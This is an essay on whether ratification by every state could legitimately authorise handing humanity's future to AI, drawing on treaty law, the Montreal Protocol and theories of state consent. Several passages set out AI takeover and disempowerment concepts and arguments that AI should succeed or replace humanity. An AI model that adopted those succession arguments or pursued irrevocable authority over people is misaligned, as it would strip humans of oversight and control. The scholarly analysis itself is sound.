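# Unanimous consent of states as authority for handing the future to AI

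## What a treaty of all states would be asked to authorise

Unanimous consent of states means that every government in the world agrees, through its own procedures, to accept the same binding rule. This is rare, but every state has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, so governments might one day agree as widely about artificial intelligence. The largest decision they could make together would be to hand humanity's future over to it. Whether their agreement would give them the right to do so is a question for political philosophy and treaty law, separate from whether the handover would turn out well.

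Public debate about AI is already largely about who gets to decide. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a few countries". Steven Boykey Sidley, who reported the remark in *Crossed Wires*, his column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, goes further. He wants to put the matter to a popular vote, though he admits he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be. A treaty is at least more familiar than a world referendum, and it comes with a procedure.

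### How states make a treaty

Most of the rules are in another treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. States first negotiate the text. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for a state without written authorisation, but other delegates may need a document called full powers. The negotiators then adopt a final text. Adoption at a conference normally takes a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, according to the treaty glossary of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A text can therefore be adopted despite a state's vote against it, but adoption does not yet bind that state.

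States then sign the treaty. If the treaty also requires ratification, signing shows only that a state is willing to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The signing state does take on one duty, to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

A state commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it. The body named in its constitution, which may be the parliament, the monarch or both, decides to join. The government then sends a signed instrument to a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the record. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) describes the same steps for accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification but is for states that never signed the treaty.

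Even then the treaty may not be in force. Treaties among many states commonly enter into force after a specified number of ratifications. If the text doesn't say when, WIPO notes, the presumption is that the treaty enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented. A state that has ratified is only a "contracting state" until the treaty is in force for it, when it becomes a party. A state that never joins is a "third state" and has no obligations under the treaty. If every state had to ratify before the treaty entered into force, the first to do so might remain a contracting state for decades, and all of them would become parties when the last one ratified.

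### Valid, legitimate, wise

A treaty made by the correct procedure is legally valid, but whether anyone had the moral right to make it is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as one of legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* distinguishes two senses of the word. In the descriptive sense, a rule is legitimate to the extent that those under it accept it and comply. In the normative sense, which is the relevant one here, legitimacy is often taken to be a right to rule, meaning that those under the rule have a moral duty to comply unless weightier duties override it. This duty does not depend on what the rule requires, so a legitimate decision can still be foolish.

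A treaty's legal validity, its legitimacy and its wisdom are separate matters, as some invented cases show. Suppose a general who seized power ratifies a treaty that sells the country's fishing grounds to a neighbour. International law lets a head of state act for the state, so the treaty may well be valid, but it is hard to see what moral right the general had to bind the fishing villages. In a second country, voters approve a treaty in a fair referendum and the foreign ministry forgets to send off the instrument of ratification. The decision is legitimate, but the state is not legally bound. In a third, an elected parliament debates openly, follows the correct procedure and ratifies a treaty that is valid and legitimate but unwise, because it pegs the currency at a ruinous rate.

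The dispute over a handover to AI is about its legitimacy. Ratification by every state would go a long way towards making the handover valid, but the decision could still be unwise, since nearly two hundred governments can make the same mistake.

### Three meanings of a handover

"Handing the future to AI" can describe quite different acts, and a treaty might authorise one of them without the others.

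At its mildest, the treaty would permit someone to build AI that humans would be unable to control, most obviously superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The treaty would give the system no official role. The system might cooperate with people, ignore them, or take everything they have, and the parties would have accepted that risk.

A grant of authority goes further, because states would permanently appoint an AI system to make the decisions that settle how civilisation develops, and people would go on living under those decisions. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) provides useful terms for this in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, although he is concerned with AI systems that seize power, whereas a treaty would give it to them. In Bales's terms, humanity is *disenfranchised* to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape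 of civilisation. People are *incapacitated* when they lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, and *dominated* when AI systems hold illegitimate power over them.

A permanent grant of authority would disenfranchise humanity almost by definition. It need not incapacitate anyone, and daily life might even improve. Whether it would also lead to domination depends on whether the AI's power would be illegitimate. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the players' consent and does not disempower them. If the consent of every state could legitimise an AI ruler in the same way, humanity could give up its say over the future without being dominated. The comparison may fail, because players can presumably quit the team, while a permanent grant could not be withdrawn. Bales adds that power may be illegitimate when its holder could use it against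 the interests of the people under it. On a view Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to control people is enough, even if it is never used. Even the mild version of the treaty, permission to build something uncontrollable, could therefore count as domination.

At its most radical, handing the future to AI means accepting that artificial beings will replace humanity. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible, that we will probably be able to design artificial creatures with far better lives, and that the resources humans consume would do more good sustaining those creatures. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable, and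 that people should be proud of it as a great transition in the universe from things that replicate to things that are designed.

Shiller denies that the argument for succession justifies acting against the wishes of people now alive, and imagines humanity dying out over generations in relative comfort. Sutton thinks the change should be voluntary. But neither explains how a whole species would volunteer. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable begins from the premise that no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view. A treaty of all states authorising succession would be a counterexample to that premise. It would also make succession a collective decision, whereas Sutton expects it to happen gradually without one.

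### The handover treaty

Of these acts, the grant of authority is closest to what treaties ordinarily do, since states have often given powers to bodies they created. An imagined text, the handover treaty, will serve as the example:

- **Article 1.** The parties give the AI system named in the annex final authority over humanity's future.
- **Article 2.** No party may withdraw from this treaty.
- **Article 3.** This treaty enters into force when every state has ratified it.

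Article 1 transfers final authority to an AI system and does not mention human extinction. But a system with that authority could decide on its own to replace humanity, so the grant implicitly permits replacement at the system's discretion. If people cannot take the authority back, they have also accepted an AI they cannot control. The system would make no commitments in return, because the Vienna Convention covers treaties between states, and the system would be the treaty's subject matter rather than a party to it.

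Article 2 resembles an existing feature of the United Nations Charter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a member state's consent to the Charter is generally understood to be irrevocable, so a state cannot leave unilaterally, although the organisation can expel it. UN members, however, keep their governments and run the organisation together. Article 2 also leaves one way out, because the Vienna Convention allows parties to end a treaty by common consent. The states of the world could therefore legally cancel the handover if every one of them agreed a second time, but the cancellation would have practical effect only if the system gave its authority back.

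Article 3 requires universal ratification, so every state recognised for the purpose must become a party. Someone has to draw up the list of those states. International law has settled criteria for statehood (a territory, a permanent population, an effective government, independence and the capacity to deal with other states), but governments still disagree about which places meet them.

The handover treaty is an authorising treaty, meaning that it permits something otherwise forbidden. If talks on a prohibiting treaty fail, for instance one against building superintelligence, the activity stays lawful wherever no other rule bars it. If talks on an authorising treaty fail, the activity stays forbidden only where a ban already existed. Without such a ban, the handover treaty would be legally unnecessary, and a company or government ready to build an uncontrollable system would have no legal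 reason to wait for the last ratification.

### Choices for the whole species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed this order, first the ban and then any permission, for human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They argued that altering the human species concerns everyone and should therefore be decided only democratically, "by a body that is representative of everyone on the planet". A footnote gives the United Nations as the only current candidate. They wanted proponents of such changes to bear the burden of proof, and saw one way to ensure this, which was to outlaw the activity so that proponents would have to change the law before proceeding. They allowed that a good case might arise some day, for instance if a catastrophe left all humans sterile and cloning could save them from extinction.

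The draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would require each state party to take all reasonable action, including criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one that carries intentional inheritable changes. Each state would also have to oversee the clinics and laboratories that handle human embryos, eggs and sperm. The draft forbids reservations, the statements by which a government exempts itself from part of a treaty. Its preamble says that no one, including nations, companies and private persons, has the moral or legal right to carry out procedures that alter the species. On this view, a state would lack that right even if it approved the procedures through its own proper process.

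Annas and colleagues give two kinds of reason for acting internationally. The first is practical, since scientists can move to another country. When American lawmakers threatened to stop the physicist Richard Seed from cloning humans, he talked of opening a clinic in Mexico. The second is that the danger falls on the whole species, because a new kind of human and the old kind might each try to destroy or enslave the other. If one state could police the whole planet, the practical reason would no longer apply, but the claim that no single nation has the authority to decide would still stand. This is the claim relevant to a handover to AI. It does not require unanimity, however, because a representative body that decides democratically can outvote a minority.

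France and Germany proposed a United Nations convention against reproductive cloning in August 2001. When about 80 countries met in February 2002, support was close to unanimous, but the United States would back only a treaty that also banned cloning for research.

By then, states had already agreed on a weaker text. UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) calls the human genome the heritage of humanity, though only "in a symbolic sense". It states that reproductive cloning "shall not be permitted", and invites states and international organisations to cooperate in identifying other practices contrary to human dignity and in taking the necessary measures. It is less strict about inheritable changes, which it gives as an example of a subject on which UNESCO's bioethics committee should give advice. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the declaration unanimously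 and by acclamation, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in December 1998.

UNESCO's members were unanimous about a text that did not bind them. UNESCO's own booklet speaks of an instrument with "no binding force", and WIPO points out that governments often choose the title "declaration" precisely because they do not intend to create obligations. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty, does create them. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* quotes its Article 13, which allows interventions on the genome only where the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. The notes to the convention warn that misuse could endanger "the species itself". By the count of the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), only 29 nations had ratified the convention.

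Astronomers who work on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, have proposed something similar. They have had a declaration of principles on what to do after a detection since 1989, and in 1995 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted protocols on whether and how to reply. Both documents went to the UN's outer space committee in 2000, as *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) recounts. The current version of the declaration is the Academy's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). It asks discoverers to report a confirmed detection to the public, to other scientists and to the UN Secretary-General. It also says that no one should reply until international consultations, conducted "through the United Nations and other broadly representative international bodies", have finished considering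 whether to answer and what to say.

The declaration's rules on replying to extraterrestrial signals are requests to researchers, and no state has signed it. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) presents it as guidance for astronomers and their institutions, and more than 350 researchers and practitioners contributed to the revision. Consultation is also weaker than consent, since a reply could be sent after a consultation even if several governments still opposed it. The declaration leaves the procedure to a separate agreement, and it has not yet been written. The declaration does have the right default for an authorising rule, which is that no reply is sent until the world has decided. However, a footnote excludes messages sent before any confirmed detection, so a group could beam a greeting at a star tomorrow without breaching the declaration.

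## How the Montreal Protocol came to bind every state

The handover treaty would bind nobody until every state had ratified it. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, took effect with thirty parties, which spent the next two decades bringing in every other state on terms that lowered the cost of joining and made it awkward to stay out.

### Two decades without every state

The protocol covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam because they were stable and non-toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published research suggesting that CFCs could reach the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, decided in 1981 to draft a treaty, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal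 Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025). The first result was the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of March 1985 (unrelated to the Vienna Convention on treaty law). It called for "appropriate measures", to be specified in later protocols. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that this two-stage design let official talks begin while states still disagreed about the science and whether to act.

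The conference that adopted the protocol met in Montreal from 14 to 16 September 1987. Every state was invited, and UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) lists 55 that took part, along with the European Economic Community. China took part, but India sent only observers. Twenty-four states and the Community signed on the last day, and there were 46 signatories when signing closed a year later. The protocol now has 198 parties, so more than two thirds of them accepted a text adopted at a conference they took no part in.

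Article 16 of the original text, reprinted in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), set two main conditions for entry into force. At least eleven states had to ratify, and together they had to account for at least two thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the chemicals in 1986. A fairly small group of states could therefore start the treaty, provided it included enough large consumers. Mexico ratified first, in March 1988. The United States followed in April, after a unanimous Senate vote. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* quotes President Reagan's statement praising that vote. By the end of the year 29 states and the European Community had deposited their instruments, and the protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989.

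The protocol had 170 parties by September 1999, by DeSombre's count. The last state to join was Timor-Leste, which had become independent only in 2002. Its prime minister, Xanana Gusmão, announced the ratification on 16 September 2009, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009) put the total at 196. The treaty became binding on Timor-Leste that December, almost 21 years after it had begun to bind the first thirty parties. Industrialised countries had been required to stop producing and consuming CFCs since 1996, apart from a few exempt uses, and developing countries had until 1 January 2010. The protocol therefore bound every state only about a fortnight before the CFC phase-out, the largest part of its work, was due to be finished. If it had contained Article 3 of the handover treaty, it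 would not have limited anyone's CFCs until December 2009.

Whether ratification is universal also depends on who is counted. The parties declared it universal in 2009, when there were 196 of them, and again at 197 and 198, because South Sudan came into existence in 2011 and Palestine joined later. The count includes the European Union, as well as the Cook Islands and Niue, which are not members of the United Nations, but it excludes Taiwan.

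The parties also did not all have the same obligations in 2009, because each amendment to the protocol must be ratified separately. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/1* (2009) marks universal ratification of the protocol but also records that only 160 parties had ratified the Beijing Amendment, then ten years old. Mauritania was the last party to ratify it, in December 2014, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol Celebrates Landmark Achievement with Universal Ratification of All Amendments* (2014).

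### The price of staying out

Article 4 of the protocol required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of entry into force. It originally restricted exports less directly. The protocol limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, so those exports counted against its own limit. The parties later replaced this rule with a ban on such exports, which remains in the current text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*.

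The article also required the parties to list finished products containing the chemicals, and those that did not object to the list had to stop buying the products from non-parties. A country that stayed outside and built its own CFC plants might therefore be unable to sell its refrigerators to most of the world. The parties also had to study a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, though they did not have to adopt one. These restrictions hurt outsiders more as membership grew. In 1989 an outsider could still trade with well over a hundred other outsiders, but ten years later there were hardly any left.

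Under an exemption from the trade ban, the parties may keep trading with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted data to prove this. So a government could refuse to ratify and still keep its trade, provided it obeyed the rules. This makes the ban look less like a punishment for withholding consent, although whether trade pressure undermines consent is a separate question.

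The handover treaty could not use a trade ban of this kind, because such a ban binds only the parties to a treaty already in force, and the handover treaty would have no parties until the last state had ratified. Anyone who wanted to press a reluctant government would have to do so without the treaty's authority.

### Ten more years, and a fund

Developing countries had used very little of the chemicals. Article 5 let a developing country delay each cut by ten years as long as its consumption stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person a year, which left many of them room to increase their use in the meantime. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls the grace period necessary to get these countries to join, since they argued that they needed the chemicals for development and that industrialised countries had emitted almost all the CFCs already in the air.

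China and India, the two largest developing countries, did not sign the protocol in 1987 or 1988. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed in London in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund. Under Article 10 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in the version now in force, industrialised parties pay into the fund according to the United Nations scale of contributions, and the fund covers "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying. If a developing country cannot comply because the money or technology has fallen short, it may notify the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office. The other parties may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the notification.

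The Multilateral Fund reports a budget of $160 million for its first three years, 1991 to 1993, and $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts total payments up to 2025 at $3.9 billion, and counts 10,584 approved projects in 144 countries by June 2026. The payments average a little more than $100 million a year, a small sum for nearly eliminating a class of industrial chemicals. The parties still bargain over the budget. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it carried over. Their expert panel had estimated that between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion was needed, the news site allAfrica reported in *Rwanda* (2026).

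### Substitutes

DeSombre shows that states negotiated the Montreal Protocol before cheap replacements for CFCs were available. DuPont, the leading American producer, had dropped most of its research into substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed it only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. That year an industry group announced that no fully satisfactory alternative would appear in the foreseeable future, and DeSombre thinks the industry believed this. Yet in 1988 DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for electronics and food packaging, and others followed in the early 1990s.

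Many of the new chemicals cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. Companies developed them because the protocol guaranteed customers and because governments then made the old chemicals expensive. The American tax on CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 by 1995. American producers came to support an international agreement during the negotiations because they expected strict rules at home anyway and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. The overall cost turned out to be far lower than many had predicted, but no state that ratified in 1988 could have been sure of that.

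### Did the inducements work?

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economists Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) tested the standard account against the record of who ratified and when, using a statistical model in which one country's choice to ratify could depend on the choices of others. If governments had hoped to free ride, benefiting from other countries' protection of the ozone layer without contributing, ratification by some should have made others less likely to ratify. The economists rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying and found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. Most countries seem to have acted without regard to what others did.

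This result is evidence against the idea that the trade ban drove ratification, because a threat to trade should matter most to a country whose main partners have already joined. It does not quite refute the idea, since a government in 1990 could have expected most of the world to join and ratified early whatever its closest partners were doing. Nor is the result evidence against the influence of the fund and the grace period, because both offered something to a developing country regardless of what its neighbours did.

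Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, suggest that the treaty may have been more symbolic than truly cooperative. If so, governments largely wrote down what they were going to do anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, by contrast, finds that the treaty made a real difference. It compares the CFC emissions implied by the protocol's terms with the path countries were on when each managed its emissions alone.

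The second view better fits what happened in industry, where companies resumed their search for substitutes because they expected regulation. On either view, though, governments did not have to accept a serious loss for the sake of a common decision. If Sandler and Murdoch are right, each government ratified because the rule already suited it, and if they are wrong, many governments ratified because the treaty was made to suit them.

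### Bound by a vote they lost

A state that ratifies the protocol also accepts a procedure that can later bind it against its will. Article 2, paragraph 9, allows the parties to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. This is called an adjustment, and it works as follows:

1. The parties review the controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels.
2. The Secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
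3. The meeting must try to reach consensus. If it fails, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the proposal.
4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice of it.

Under the original text, the two-thirds majority needed to adopt an adjustment also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the big users great weight. Since the London Amendment, it has instead had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. Neither group can impose an adjustment on the other, but no single state can veto one.

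DeSombre finds it astonishing that so little had been written about this rule. Most treaties either let a state opt out of a new obligation or require its ratification first, but the adjustment rule does neither. Some of the largest changes were made by adjustment. The 1987 text required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and adjustments changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996, which bound each country without ratification by its parliament.

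In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus rather than by vote. The possibility of a vote presumably helps, because a government that expects to lose has reason to settle. The voting rule covers only the amounts and dates for listed chemicals. Adding a new class of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. After four years under the controls, a party that finds an adjustment intolerable can also leave the protocol on a year's notice.

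The protocol is a weaker precedent for unanimity than its 198 ratifications suggest, because every state agreed to the procedure but not necessarily to each result. A government that ratified in 1988 accepted a 50 per cent cut and the possibility that others would vote for a full one. A treaty on AI might work the same way, with a mild text that every state could ratify and a clause allowing two thirds of them to extend an AI system's powers. Universal ratification of that treaty would be weak evidence that every state had consented to the powers the system ended up with.

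### CFC-11

Cheating began early. DeSombre describes a black market in the 1990s that was second in value only to narcotics smuggling in some American ports. The best-known breach came later, after every state had joined.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used mainly to make insulating foam, were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012, an increase of roughly a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The stations were too far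 from much of the world to locate the rest.

Global emissions then fell quickly, by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. This brought them back to roughly their level before the rise, and eastern China accounted for a large share of the drop. It is hard to call China a defector, since producing CFC-11 was illegal under Chinese law and the most likely culprits were factories that wanted a cheap ingredient for foam. But the episode shows that a government can ratify a treaty while people on its territory violate it. Scientists detected the emissions because CFC-11 mixes into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it without the offender's permission.

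A similar puzzle is now open over HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas. There is a persistent gap between the emissions that countries report and the amounts that scientists observe in the atmosphere. The parties discussed the gap at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

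### The last tenth

Not every party has ratified the protocol's newest amendment, the Kigali Amendment. Delegates adopted it on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation and an all-night session, to cut back hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses. The amendment needed only twenty ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 1 January 2019, as the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) recounts. Of the 198 parties, 169 had ratified it by November 2025 and 176 a year later.

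allAfrica names the 22 that remain, and they make an odd collection. Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Algeria are on the list, but so are Ukraine, Yemen and Sudan, which have had wars to attend to, and Monaco, Dominica and Antigua and Barbuda, which can hardly have much to lose. Some of these governments may object to the amendment. Others have probably just not got round to it. Under a rule of unanimity the difference would not matter, and ten years after its adoption the amendment would still bind no one. The 175 parties that had ratified by October 2026 represented over 92 per cent of the world's population.

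Few other treaties have come as close to binding every state. The protocol and its parent convention were the first treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General to achieve universal participation. The Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war had achieved it a few years earlier, but their depositary is Switzerland.

| Treaty | Adopted | Parties | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions | 1949 | 196 | No UN member |
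| Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons | 1968 | About 190 | India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 198 | No UN member |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | 1989 | 196 | The United States, which signed in 1995 |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | 1992 | 198 | The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave |

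These numbers reflect different degrees of agreement. Many governments joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child with reservations, whereas the Montreal Protocol allows none. The climate convention is a framework that leaves most of the hard commitments to other agreements. The non-proliferation treaty deals most directly with who may hold a dangerous technology, and of the four UN members that never joined it, all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them.

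The Montreal Protocol also had an unusually favourable subject. It covers particular man-made chemicals with a limited range of uses, and DeSombre warns that newer environmental problems are unlikely to be so limited. Nearly everyone stood to gain from keeping the ozone layer. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from an environmental institute in Washington, credits the phase-out with avoiding hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer and cataracts in the United States alone. Where a government did stand to lose, the fund could usually cover the loss, because engineers can calculate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. There is no known way to calculate what a state should receive for giving up its say over the future.

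The parties also had to change their minds on one large point. They had welcomed HFCs as a replacement that spared the ozone layer, without taking account of what these gases do to the climate. The Kigali Amendment corrected this. Governments could adopt it because they had kept the power to revise their own treaty, a power that the states that ratified the handover treaty would have given away.

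## Why a state's consent might confer authority

When the Montreal Protocol became binding on Timor-Leste in December 2009, nobody had to explain by what right, because Timor-Leste's government had agreed to it. Supporters of the handover treaty would rely on the same idea. In steps, their argument is:

1. A person who freely agrees to an arrangement has a duty to keep to it, and the arrangement does that person no wrong.
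2. A state stands to other states as a person stands to other people.
3. So a state that ratifies a treaty has a duty to keep to it, and the treaty does that state no wrong.
4. Every state ratifies the handover treaty.
5. So every state has a duty to keep to the handover treaty, and the treaty wrongs none of them.

International courts have described states' consent as the source of their obligations for a century. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, ruling on a dispute between France and Turkey, held that the legal rules binding on states come from their own free will, as the international lawyer Samantha Besson (2016) recounts in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*. But this supports only the conclusion that a treaty accepted by every state wrongs no state. To conclude that it wrongs nobody, one has to add that a treaty cannot wrong the people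 of a country whose state has accepted it.

People also tend to confuse two claims about consent. One is that every state's consent is *sufficient*, so a treaty is legitimate once all have ratified it. The other is that it is *necessary*, so a treaty is not legitimate if even one state refuses. Neither claim implies the other. A patient's consent is necessary for an operation, but the surgeon must also be competent. Either parent's signature may be sufficient for a school trip, so neither is necessary. Supporters of a handover need the claim that consent is sufficient, while a government that wants to stop one needs only the claim that it is necessary. The political theorist David van Rooyen (2019), in *The Legitimacy of International Law*, examines the two claims separately and concludes that state consent is not sufficient, though it may be necessary for treaties that set up cooperation.

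### Binding oneself

The first premise describes something people do every day. The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, gives the example of promising to meet someone for lunch, which creates a duty that did not exist before. On Van Rooyen's account, consent has this power because it protects people's control over their own lives. A neighbour may drive someone's car only with the owner's permission, so the owner controls who uses it. This is the reasoning behind the maxim that a willing person is not wronged.

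Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, denied that consent alone could justify the authority of law. As Besson reports the objection, people can consent to do wrong. A hired killer who has promised to commit a murder has no duty to commit it, so agreement by itself cannot give a rule its authority. Raz accepted consent only as an extra reason to respect a law that already meets some independent test. A defender of the argument can narrow the premise so that an agreement binds unless it wrongs someone outside it. If every state joined the handover treaty, no state would be left outside to be wronged. But this reply works only if a treaty can wrong no one but states, which brings in the second premise.

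Another difficulty is that a state may consent to an unfair agreement because it has little choice. The International Monetary Fund lends to governments in a currency crisis on condition that they change their economic policies, and a government that is running out of foreign money can hardly refuse. Critics say the Fund forced Argentina into damaging spending cuts in 2001. Christiano holds that such agreements can be morally defective even when both sides entered them knowingly and voluntarily. Van Rooyen replies that an unfair agreement can still create a duty, and repeats Christiano's own warning that rich states might stop making agreements with poor ones if only equal bargains were binding.

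The size of the promise also matters. Article 1 is a much larger promise than agreeing to have lunch, because it commits states to accept whatever an AI decides, permanently. States made a somewhat similar commitment when they joined the United Nations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the Charter also governs how later rules are made, so members accepted a process whose results they could not foresee, although they do take part in it.

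### Is a state like a person?

The second premise is much weaker. The comparison goes back to a time when the sovereign might be a king, whose will could be taken as the state's. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, a prominent critic of state consent, calls it "discredited and erroneous" to treat states as moral persons. In the passage, which van Rooyen quotes, he describes states as institutional resources for human beings.

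Van Rooyen accepts this and concludes that, because one person cannot normally consent for another, the French state cannot consent for a baker in Lyon unless the baker has somehow authorised it, just as France cannot consent for Turkey. When a state agrees to a harm, a few representatives accept it on behalf of millions of other people, so it is misleading to call the result self-harm.

Treaties have long placed duties on citizens as well as governments, which gives citizens more reason to object when their state consents for them. The Nuremberg tribunal held in 1946 that men, not abstract entities, commit crimes against international law. In 1964 the European Court of Justice held that the member states of the European Community had created a body of law that bound both themselves and their nationals. The handover treaty would go much further, since everyone alive would be subject to the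 AI's decisions.

Van Rooyen sees one exception, in countries where a treaty has no effect at home until the legislature turns it into domestic law. People there obey an act of their own parliament, so whether they have a duty to obey it depends on the parliament's legitimacy rather than the treaty's. This is little help with a handover, because a parliament that passed the necessary act would be giving away the powers that let voters replace it and let later parliaments repeal the act.

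If states are only instruments of their people, a state's consent can count only as a proxy for the people's consent, and the people must have authorised that proxy. Hardly anyone has expressly authorised their state to consent for them. David Hume remarked in the eighteenth century that the people's consent was the best foundation of government but had very seldom been the actual one. Van Rooyen therefore argues that voters in a fair election authorise their representatives to use their own judgment abroad, even where many of those voters would have chosen differently. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary treaties between democracies, but it weakens the second premise to the claim that a state can speak for its people if they have authorised it to.

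### Consent without the comparison

Several writers defend a role for state consent without treating states as persons. Christiano starts from the view that individuals everywhere ought to have an equal voice in the institutions they share. He still supports state consent, because states remain by far the most important means of making large-scale power accountable to ordinary people. If a treaty binds a state only with its agreement, the people who can vote its government out have some say over the treaty. A majority vote across borders would protect them less well. In a joint vote of Chinese and Vietnamese citizens, everyone would count equally, but the much larger Chinese population could override Vietnam's laws and traditions.

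Christiano attaches four conditions. The consenting states must be highly representative of their people. Experts may write detailed rules only if they pursue the aims of the states they work for. The states must negotiate as equals, which takes more than the absence of force and fraud. And no state may refuse, for bad reasons, to cooperate on morally required aims, such as avoiding a global environmental catastrophe. Equality is the hardest condition to meet. Christiano (2016) admits in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* that states cannot fully meet it while bargaining power depends on wealth, and suggests two partial remedies, open treaty conferences and coalitions of poor countries modelled on trade unions. Even a handover treaty ratified by every state would fail to meet these conditions if some of the governments were dictatorships or a few rich countries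 had dictated the text.

Matthew Lister defends state consent more directly in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*. Lister grants that a narrow set of fundamental prohibitions binds states whether or not they have agreed, but argues that actual consent is both possible and appropriate for much of the rest of international law, because cooperation among states differs from life inside one. Van Rooyen similarly points out that almost nobody has ever formally agreed to have a government, whereas governments regularly agree to treaties. This advantage would disappear after a handover, because people born later would be subject to the AI much as people today are subject to the state they are born into.

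Besson argues that international law gets its legitimacy mostly from its ability to coordinate states that need to act together and reasonably disagree about how, and not at all from their consent. She makes an exception when a democratic state refuses a treaty, which then creates no moral duty for that state, because its citizens are entitled to an equal voice and have no other way to exercise it internationally. A state that does consent only confirms authority that the rule has on other grounds.

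On Besson's account, universal ratification would show that no democracy had used its exception, but it would not establish the AI's authority. The theory doesn't rule out the handover, since an AI might turn out to be very good at coordinating people who disagree. But supporters would have to show this with evidence other than the ratifications.

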